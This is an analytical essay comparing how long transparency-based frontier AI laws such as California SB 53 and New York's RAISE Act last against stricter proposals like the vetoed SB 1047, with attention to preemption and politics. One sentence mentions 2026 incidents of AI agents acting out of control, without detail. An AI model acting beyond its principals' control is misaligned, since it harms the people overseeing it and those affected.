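# Whether light, transparency-based frontier AI laws last longer than stricter ones

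## What transparency laws and stricter laws require, and what it means for a law to last

Frontier AI laws govern the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They aim mainly at rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised. California passed the first such law in the United States, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed that December and Illinois in 2026. All three rely mostly on transparency, requiring developers to publish their safety plans and tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. California's stricter SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and barred the release of models that carried an unreasonable risk of mass harm.

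Supporters of the lighter laws say they accepted weaker rules so that the rules would survive. Critics answer that opponents of regulation attack weak rules anyway, and that a weak law can limit how strict later laws can be. Testing either claim requires a way to compare how strict the laws are and a definition of lasting that covers more than avoiding repeal.

### Which developers the laws cover

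A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models using more than a set amount of computing. SB 53 sets this threshold at 10^26 operations, which are single calculations such as additions. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in AGORA's public archive of AI legislation, includes any later fine-tuning in the total, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A company also counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold.

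The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the California law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The article also mistakenly places 10^26 operations far beyond any existing model. If that were true, the law would cover almost no one.

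SB 53 bases its threshold on computing, although the worry is danger. California's legislature wanted to cover frontier AI without burdening smaller companies, and SB 53 calls for a simple threshold that companies can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Dangerousness meets none of these criteria, since nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists. Computing does better because a developer has to budget for it in advance.

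The computing threshold is only a proxy for risk, however, and Brookings reports the worry that it creates a "regulatory cliff", with companies stopping just short of it. According to SB 53's findings, smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks, and the state may then need more legislation. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, so it matters who can change it. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the threshold by regulation. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year, and the legislature has to vote on them.

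### A scale of duties, from light to strict

A transparency duty requires a company to publish or report something but sets no safety standard for it to meet. A substantive duty requires the company to do something or refrain from it, such as passing an audit or holding back a dangerous model. Most of the laws combine several duties, and the two kinds are not always easy to separate.

The lightest duty is to publish a safety framework, which describes how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must address, including the capabilities at which the company considers a model dangerous and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company decides what to say on each topic, so a framework with weak safeguards can meet the publication duty. But SB 53 goes slightly beyond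 disclosure, because a large developer must also "comply with" its framework and can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company can still rewrite the framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which each law defines differently, to the authorities. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger. The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. In these three states, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Utah Legislature's bill *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), known as HB 286, has no such condition, so a large developer would have had to report a theft that hurt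 nobody.

Whistleblower protection goes a step beyond disclosure rules because it restricts what a company may do to its staff, though its purpose is still to bring information out. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who complained. New York's law has no such protection. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois goes beyond California on this point, but the anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors that it cites are already in SB 53.

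The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may have no financial stake in the company, must have access to unredacted documents, and writes a report that the company has to publish with redactions. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works. That is partly right, but an audit is only as strict as the rules it checks. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the company did what the law's framework section requires, which largely means following a plan that the company wrote.

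A standard of care changes what counts as compliance. The text of SB 1047, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to keep their models from causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. A court would have weighed the quality of a company's safety plan, how faithfully the company followed it, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. A company could have followed its own plan exactly and still broken the law because the plan was poor.

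SB 1047 also required developers to have a shutdown capability before training began, meaning they could stop the training run and every copy of the model under their control. The requirement did not cover copies that outsiders had downloaded and ran themselves. Critics nonetheless called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

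Stricter measures include release bans and liability for harm. SB 1047 prohibited commercial or public use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and New York's bill, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, similarly banned deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum labels the New York ban "strict liability", which is misleading because a company could argue that the risk was reasonable. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm however careful it was.

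A law's penalties can be light or heavy regardless of the duties it imposes. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. The bill covered only models whose training cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalty was at least about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

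The table orders the AI laws and proposals roughly from light to strict. Colorado's act concerns discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it is not a frontier law, but it is an example of a strict law that the state legislature replaced.

| Law or proposal | Strictest duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Federal moratorium (2025) | None; it would have barred state AI rules for ten years | Congress dropped it |
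| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Safety framework and 72-hour incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Framework, 15-day reports, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| Utah HB 286 | As SB 53, plus a child protection plan | Never became law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit | Starts in 2027, audits in 2028 |
| California's 2026 proposals | Outside audits and shutdown powers | Under debate in 2026 |
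| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; the voluntary Code describes how | Partly in application, other parts delayed |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Reasonable care against discrimination | Legislature replaced it before it applied |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Ban on deploying models with unreasonable risk | New York rewrote it in 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Audits, reasonable care, shutdown capability, release ban | Governor vetoed it in 2024 |

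### Five questions about durability

A law is durable to the extent that it stays in force, keeps its content and is enforced after it passes. People who argue about whether a law "survived" often mean different parts of this, so it helps to ask five questions separately.

1. Did the bill become law? SB 1047 passed the legislature and fell to a veto. Utah's HB 286 did not get that far: the legislative tracker BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) lists it as dead on 6 March 2026.

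2. Did the law take effect on time? Legislatures can postpone a law without touching a word of its duties. New York's RAISE Act originally had a start date 90 days after it became law, which would have fallen in March 2026. The amendments in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* moved the start to 1 January 2027.

3. Did its content survive amendment? The same amendments removed the ban on risky deployment and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Weakening a law that stays on the books is hollowing out. It can also happen without any vote, through narrow definitions or through an agency that does nothing.

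4. Did a higher level of government displace it? Federal law can override state law, and state law can override a city's. SB 53 yields expressly wherever federal law preempts it, and it sweeps aside local rules on catastrophic AI risk dating from 2025 onwards.

5. Did anyone enforce the law, or later strengthen it? In California only the attorney general can sue for these civil penalties, so enforcement depends on one office's priorities. An absence of penalties is hard to read, since it may mean that companies comply or that nobody is looking. As for strengthening, New York's new state office may consider further reporting and publication requirements through its own rules, while California would need new legislation.

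SB 53 also allows an outcome between survival and displacement. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, calls this "cooperative AI federalism". A company that opts in must meet the federal standard, and failing to do so still breaks California law. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require independent audits about as strict as the state's own.

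### Floor and ceiling preemption

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, comes in two forms with opposite consequences for strict states. In a hypothetical example, the state of Alder requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, while the state of Birch also requires a yearly audit. Congress then passes a law that requires only published frameworks.

If the federal law is a floor, it sets a minimum, and stricter state laws remain in force. Alder keeps its incident reports, Birch keeps its incident reports and audits, and states that had no law are now covered by the federal one. If the federal law is a ceiling, it sets a maximum, and stricter state laws no longer apply. Birch loses its audits and incident reports, and Alder loses its incident reports too, even though its law is lighter.

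A light state law is therefore safe from a federal ceiling only if the ceiling is at least as strict as the law, and the state doesn't control where Congress sets it. Congress could also bar states from regulating AI without creating a federal duty, as the ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have done. Alder and Birch would then both end up with no requirements in force.

### Two ways to fail

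A law can take effect on time and never be amended or preempted by Congress, yet not change how any company handles its models. This could happen if a state requires safety frameworks but every developer posts ten bland pages, no event ever meets the definition of an incident, and the attorney general never opens an investigation. Such a law may even do some harm if legislators and the public come to believe that someone is overseeing developers.

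A strict bill that never passes binds no one, even if its duties might have changed how companies behave. It can still lead to a later law, as SB 1047 led to SB 53, but a vetoed bill's call for a shutdown capability gives developers no legal reason to build one.

The empty law needs enforcement or amendment, while the defeated bill needs votes, and winning them may mean dropping some of its duties. Ranking laws by years in force would put the empty law above a strict one that worked for three years before its repeal. Ranking them by their texts alone would put SB 1047 near the top, although it never took effect.

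## The case for starting light and the case against it

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. In an interview with Frazier and Rozenshtein for *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast on AI and law, he called SB 1047 a liability law that "didn't fly" and SB 53 a transparency law. Whether retreating to a lighter law works depends on what happens after it passes. Supporters and critics of light laws each rely on a series of predictions, some of which could be wrong even if the others are right.

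### Why a light law might last and grow

The first argument for starting light is that a light bill makes fewer enemies and is therefore easier to pass. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener kept its two least controversial parts, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. He added transparency duties only after Newsom's expert group had recommended them. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, he ended one social media post about the new version with "No liability." He wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 to ask for their input. Most industry executives then stayed neutral, according to the newsletter of the advocacy group Project Liberty. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* suggests that more transparency bills may follow, since broader state AI laws have met heavy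 resistance from business.

Opposition is hard to count, though, because a company can stay neutral while its trade association lobbies against a bill. Lima-Strong reported in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (2025) that Meta called SB 53 a positive step, while trade groups whose members include some of the large AI companies urged Newsom to veto it. The prediction is wrong if light bills face as much organised opposition as strict ones, counting trade groups and campaign money, or if they fail as often.

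Companies that already do what a law requires should also have little reason to seek its repeal. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, arguing that it would formalise what Anthropic and several rivals already did, and that competition could otherwise tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. If so, a company that already pays for such programmes gains from a law that makes its competitors pay for them too.

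But a company can accept a duty and still want a different government to impose it. Brookings notes that OpenAI and Google did not oppose SB 53 but stressed the need for federal preemption, and Anthropic also says it would prefer federal rules. Support for an equivalent federal law would fit the prediction. The prediction would be doubtful if companies that already publish safety frameworks funded a campaign to repeal SB 53 or to override it without replacing it.

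Supporters also expect a light law to give Congress less reason to preempt it. The title of From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal* suggests that SB 1047 provoked a preemption proposal before there was a final decision on the bill. Its author drafted a federal bill against state laws of that kind with Dean Ball, later an AI adviser in the Trump White House, and another colleague. Advocates of preemption complain mainly that state rules are burdensome and that they differ from state to state. A light law that several states copy weakens both complaints, and MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, suggested that matching laws in California and New York could better withstand federal preemption.

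SB 53's clause on accepting federal incident reports serves the same purpose. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call it a template for fitting state and federal oversight together. Wiener went further in February 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports him saying that SB 53 would make a good national standard. This part of the argument can be checked against the text of preemption bills, because a law gains no protection from being light if the bills override light and strict laws alike. The question was already open in June 2025, when Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, assessed how exposed five kinds of state law, including developer transparency laws, were to the proposed moratorium.

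The last prediction is that light laws produce the information and the offices that stricter rules need. Singer, a lead writer of the expert group's report, and Phillips-Robins describe SB 53 as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that lawmakers need reports from developers before they can write good rules, because nobody yet agrees on standards for dangerous model behaviour. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also holds that regulation needs an empirical basis and calls SB 1047 "maximalist", but it was criticising a later California procurement order, not endorsing SB 53.

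Institutions matter as well as data. California's Office of Emergency Services now has to receive incident reports, and from 2027 it must publish anonymised summaries of them. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under the next governor. Anthropic called SB 53 a foundation and asked for more detail on companies' tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that published safety policies could also help a judge or jury decide what counts as reasonable care, which would not require another vote in the legislature.

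The prediction that companies' filings will lead to stricter rules is the hardest of the four to refute. Reason says useful filings would help the state respond to risks, but empty ones could push legislators "toward heavier tools". If good and bad filings both lead to stricter rules, almost any later law will seem to confirm the prediction. The clearest evidence against it would be a state that collects reports for years and never changes its law, or one that tightens the law for unrelated reasons, though a shortage of reports would also count. Singer and Phillips-Robins warn that SB 53 sets a high bar for reportable incidents, which lightens the burden on companies but leaves governments with less information.

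Some researchers reject the idea that evidence has to come first. In comments published by LawAI (2025), Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold argue that well-scoped liability works well under uncertainty. Courts judge a company after harm has occurred, so the legislature need not know in advance which precautions work. Ball also relies on courts, but he argues in *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that existing common law already provides accountability and that prescriptive safety rules would probably cause more problems than they solve. Wiener and Ball can therefore back similar transparency duties while disagreeing about whether anything stricter should follow.

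### Why a light law might be attacked, copied or emptied

Most of these critics did not want SB 53 to fail. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group, co-sponsored it, and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, lists TechEquity, Common Sense and Common Cause among its supporters. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls it a good first step. The critics worry about what happens if lawmakers stop there.

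Part of the worry is that opponents attack light rules too, with different complaints. Transformer found that companies and trade groups had shifted their objections from liability to needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," Encode's Nathan Calvin told the publication. In 2024, the trade group Chamber of Progress was among those warning that SB 1047's liability rules would stifle small companies. A year later, Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* cited an analyst's argument, made for the group, that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm".

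The White House was just as harsh. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* reports that a draft executive order from late 2025 described SB 53 as a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". Some objections would remain however light the law became. Omaar (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, sees some merit in SB 53's content but objects that a state enacted it, and would have counted it as progress had Congress done so. Critics of starting light would be wrong on this point if opponents stopped fighting light laws after they passed, or if they tried to repeal and preempt only strict ones.

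A weak law may also reduce the will to pass a better one. Legislators have limited time, and a signed bill lets them tell voters that they have dealt with the problem. The headline of Winshell (2025), *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also says that the law "trades away" safety and liability provisions. Calvin told The New Republic that some companies aim to grow and embed themselves quickly, so that when the public demands changes it will be too late for meaningful oversight. On this view, if legislators spend three years watching how a weak law works, the companies will become harder to regulate in the meantime.

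However, Ball told Transformer that he doubted SB 53 would relieve the public's main concerns about AI, and an unsatisfied public might keep demanding action. Singer and Phillips-Robins thought California's law could also help supporters of New York's RAISE Act, who could now argue that New York should at least match it. Critics fear that California's standard will instead become the most anyone asks for. If a legislature passed much stricter duties within a few years of a light law, that would show that the first law had not exhausted the legislature's will to regulate.

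Encode's Adam Billen, quoted in AI News' *California’s new AI safety law* (2025), expected a federal bill that would override state laws while its backers presented it as a middle ground. He said California's SB 53 covers a particular subset of AI risks and would be a poor replacement for every state AI bill. Ball's proposal shows how such an exchange could work. It would require large developers to disclose their approach to frontier risks, a duty that Ball says "builds off" the California law, and developers of widely used models to publish how they intend those models to behave. In return, states could not enact new AI laws on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health for three years. Ball considers the disclosure duties a small burden on the industry, since most frontier developers already write such documents. The federal duties would continue after the ban expired.

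Another reason Americans for Responsible Innovation treats a state law and an identical federal law differently is that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a weak statute, while Congress can take years to make a change that almost everyone agrees on. The group therefore wants any federal law to include outside verification, minimum standards, an agency that can update the rules, and emergency powers, all of which SB 53 lacks.

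The most developed federal proposal only partly matches this fear. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, combines a three-year preemption clause with transparency duties and outside verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so it goes further than SB 53 on audits. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, still opposed preempting state laws in exchange for these duties. In remarks carried by ArcaMax, he said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" and pointed to state laws on child safety and consumer protection that do more.

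The critics' case would be weaker if Congress set a floor that states could exceed, or a ceiling well above SB 53. Evidence that Congress would have sought the same preemption without a light state law to copy would also weaken it. The moratorium proposed in 2025 came before SB 53 and contained no transparency duty, so a light law might shape the terms of federal preemption without being the reason for it.

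Critics also predict that a light law can lose its force without any action by Congress. Developers write and revise their own safety plans, so they can remove the substance from them while the statute stays the same. Americans for Responsible Innovation says SB 53 would let a company declare that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. The law has no systematic checks, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

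Wiener accepts much of this description. In the *Scaling Laws* interview he agreed that a company without a safety policy could simply say so, but he expected that few if any would, because of the blowback. He and the critics disagree about how much concern for reputation restrains developers. If a developer weakens its safety plan and customers, staff and the press barely react, the critics are right. If public pressure makes it reverse the change, or most developers keep strict plans after a competitor loosens its own, Wiener's view looks better.

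Both sides cite the same expert report. Its leaders said in a statement published by the Office of the Governor of California (2025) that SB 53 "moves us towards" the principle of trust but verify. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the report's warning that transparency alone is not enough and independent verification is necessary. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten AI governance principles and found only partial or vague alignment. This supports the complaint that the law is thin, but it cannot show what companies will do under it.

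### Party control, timing and public alarm

A third view is that how long a law lasts depends less on its text than on who governs when it passes and how frightened voters are. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued in late 2026 that California could pass far stricter rules because Democrats held more than two-thirds of both chambers and the outgoing and incoming governors both backed tougher regulation. About three-quarters of Californians had wanted mandatory safety testing even before that year's incidents of AI agents acting out of control. Wiblin also thought Congress was unlikely to override those rules, given the voter backlash against AI.

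Wiblin's reasons for optimism about preemption have little to do with the strictness of any state law. Others describe the federal fight similarly. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported that Trahan's work with a Republican put her at odds with House Democratic leaders, who were preparing their own AI agenda for the midterm elections. On the right, Representative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

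Public support alone was not enough to enact SB 1047, however. Wiener cited polls in which nearly 80 percent of Californians backed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it. Frazier doubted that such polls mean much, and Wiener conceded that voters cared less about AI safety than about housing or some healthcare issues. According to Transformer, Newsom's possible presidential run in 2028 gave him a reason to confront large technology companies when he was deciding on SB 53, but he also needed the industry's money.

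If political climate rather than strictness decides a bill's fate, a light bill and a strict bill should fare alike when the same legislature considers them in the same year, and the same design should fare differently under different parties. Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 cannot settle the question, because the bills differed in strictness but were also separated by a year, a veto and an expert report. A steady preference for one design through a change of political climate would count against this view. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of such a preference in several states, which have converged on published safety frameworks even though the federal government has turned against state regulation.

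The third view applies less easily to courts, because a legislative majority cannot vote a lawsuit away. Wiblin considers legal challenges a bigger risk to California's proposals than Congress. He expects companies to argue that the proposals violate free speech and reach beyond California's borders, and that the power to order a shutdown violates due process. A law that only requires disclosure would avoid the due process argument, but it might still face the free speech argument because requiring companies to publish information compels speech.

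## California's SB 1047, the strict bill that was vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, both chambers of California's legislature passed it that August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill is the obvious example for the argument that strict frontier AI bills fail, but how strongly it supports that argument depends on what the final text required and why Newsom vetoed it.

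### What the final text required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the enrolled version sent to the governor, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The bill's duties aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find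 elsewhere.

The bill would have let developers decide when to use their shutdown capability, but it would have required them to describe the conditions for a shutdown in their safety plans and consider whether one could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have had to be able to shut down customers' training runs, and to check the identity and purpose of any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model.

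The bill called the safety plan a "safety and security protocol". The plan had to contain protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care, and it had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of carrying it out, review it every year, publish a redacted copy, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

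Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill would also have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, or using them internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. For example, a developer could not have used such a model to write its own software, even if it never released the model.

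From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. The audit would have covered all the duties described so far, including reasonable care, and so would have gone further than the Illinois audit. Anthropic (2024) pointed out in a letter to Newsom that developers would not have had to adopt the auditors' recommendations.

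The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Theft of a model's weights would have counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

### Penalties and the standard of liability

The bill would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, based on average cloud prices at the time of training. For a model that took $400 million of computing to train, the caps would have been $40 million and $120 million. Penalties applied to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Under the enrolled text, injury to one person was enough, a lower bar than the critical harm to which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz ties the fines (thezvi,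 *Guide to SB 1047*).

Because of the harm condition, a developer that skipped its audit without hurting or endangering anyone would not have owed a penalty under this formula, though the attorney general could have asked a court to order the audit. SB 53, the lighter law, has smaller penalties, but they are easier to trigger because the attorney general can seek one from a company that merely fails to file a required report.

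To hold a developer liable for harm under the final text of SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to show a violation as well as the harm. For most of the safety duties, that meant showing that the developer had not taken reasonable care. Transformer's description of the bill, that it would have held large AI companies liable for catastrophic harms caused by their models, sounds more like strict liability. If a terrorist had used a model to help build a weapon, strict liability would have required the developer to pay even if it had tested the model rigorously and followed a better plan than its competitors had. Under SB 1047, a court could have found that the same developer took reasonable care and owed nothing.

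The ban on risky releases is harder to classify because it depended on whether an unreasonable risk existed and did not mention the developer's care. The attorney general might have argued that a company broke the ban by releasing a dangerous model even if careful testing had missed the danger. But a court would still have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, which probably brings the test close to ordinary negligence.

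Startup founders also worried that courts might later reject their view of a risk, and the reasonable care standard does not remove that worry. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* quotes a critic who asked how anyone could know that a judge and jury ten years later would agree with a developer. The final text listed factors for courts to consider but called them "not conclusive".

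### What the August amendments changed

The bill was stricter until 15 August 2024, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed it with a long list of amendments. Nathan Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

| Subject | Before 15 August | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" that a model was safe | Reasonable care |
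| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Compliance documents | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no new criminal liability |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Court orders | Bill named shutdown and deletion as remedies | Ordinary rules for injunctions |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent spending floor | No duties below $10 million of computing |
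| Prices | Developers and cloud providers had to set uniform prices | Dropped |

A few changes made the bill stricter. Companies would have had to publish their plans and audit reports, instead of only sending them to the new regulator as in the earlier version. The state agency's rules for auditors became binding, and the attorney general could seek penalties from auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. Wiener kept the shutdown capability, the yearly audit and the release ban.

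The changes made Anthropic more favorable to the bill, which it had earlier offered to support if Wiener amended it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom on 21 August that the new version was about halfway between the original and what the company had asked for, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Anthropic still worried that vague audit rules and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred could lead to overreach.

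Most of the prominent opponents did not change their position after the amendments. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had written to Newsom on 15 August to urge a veto, and two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, wrote again four days later after reading the amendments. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) thanked Wiener for the improvements but still opposed the bill because they thought the science of testing AI models was too immature to support such a restrictive law. They also argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly and that the federal government should take the lead.

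However, Lofgren and Eshoo said they would support the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster, and called the new public reporting duty positive. SB 53 later kept versions of all three. Their letter is therefore good evidence that a lighter bill could win over some opponents of SB 1047 if it dropped the stricter parts.

No amendment could have satisfied OpenAI (2024), because it objected to any state oversight of the risks from frontier models. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate these models because of the risks to national security, and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. That is nearly right, since Kwon hardly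 discussed how the duties would work. His objection to state oversight also applies to a state law that requires only disclosure.

### The votes and the coalitions

The Senate passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the Assembly vote on 28 August as 48 to 16 and the Senate's final approval the next day as 30 to 9. Early reports of the Assembly vote differ. Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 for Bloomberg on the evening of the vote, and Wiener's office announced 49 to 15.

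Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine while the bill became lighter. The amendments may well have prevented a worse result, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought they made passage in the Assembly more likely. But by August the companies had been campaigning against the bill for months, and that campaign appears to have lost it more Senate votes than the amendments gained.

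In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener), Wiener called even this bill a "light touch" measure that wrote into law what the largest companies had already promised voluntarily. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton supported it for nearly the opposite reason, saying that the risks called for "legislation with real teeth". The sponsors also cited the support of Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher. Other supporters included Elon Musk and former OpenAI employees turned whistleblowers (CalMatters, 2024).

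The opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom later chose to help lead his expert group. CalMatters reports that they mainly objected to the cost of compliance, especially for startups, and feared that legal liability would discourage companies from releasing open-source models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz described the opposition as the broadest and most bipartisan he had ever seen, according to Tong of Reuters.

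Startups opposed the bill even though its cost threshold would have exempted nearly all of them. Lofgren and Eshoo gave one reason for this opposition, arguing that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies could shape the rules to protect themselves. They also argued that small companies that build on openly released models would suffer if the releases stopped.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late. If he is right, the bill might have faced less opposition had it started out in its August form, even with its audits and release ban.

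### Did Newsom object to strictness or to the trigger?

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, spent more words on which models the bill covered than on what it required of them. He argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" by targeting only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied "stringent standards" to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky.

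Of the changes that would have addressed Newsom's two complaints, adding small models would have made the bill cover more companies, while exempting low-risk uses would have made it cover less of what large models do. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said that, according to Newsom, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He added that he would have welcomed the criticism while he could still change the text.

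In his veto message, Newsom did not mention the audits, the shutdown capability, the release ban or the size of the fines. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. Contrary to OpenAI's position, he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. Taken at face value, the message leaves room for a strict law with a better trigger and more evidence behind it.

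Governor Newsom's later decisions make it hard to accept that he vetoed SB 1047 because of its size-based trigger. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes as a streamlined successor. If a size-based trigger creates a false sense of security, SB 53 has the same flaw, since its scope depends on computing power and revenue. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's liability for downstream harm, audits, shutdown capability and release ban.

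In 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop certification rules for companies that sell AI to California. The R Street Institute argues that these rules ignore context in the same way he had criticised in SB 1047. The comparison is imperfect, since a condition for winning a state contract is much milder than a ban on releasing a model, but it suggests that regulating by context was not a fixed principle for him.

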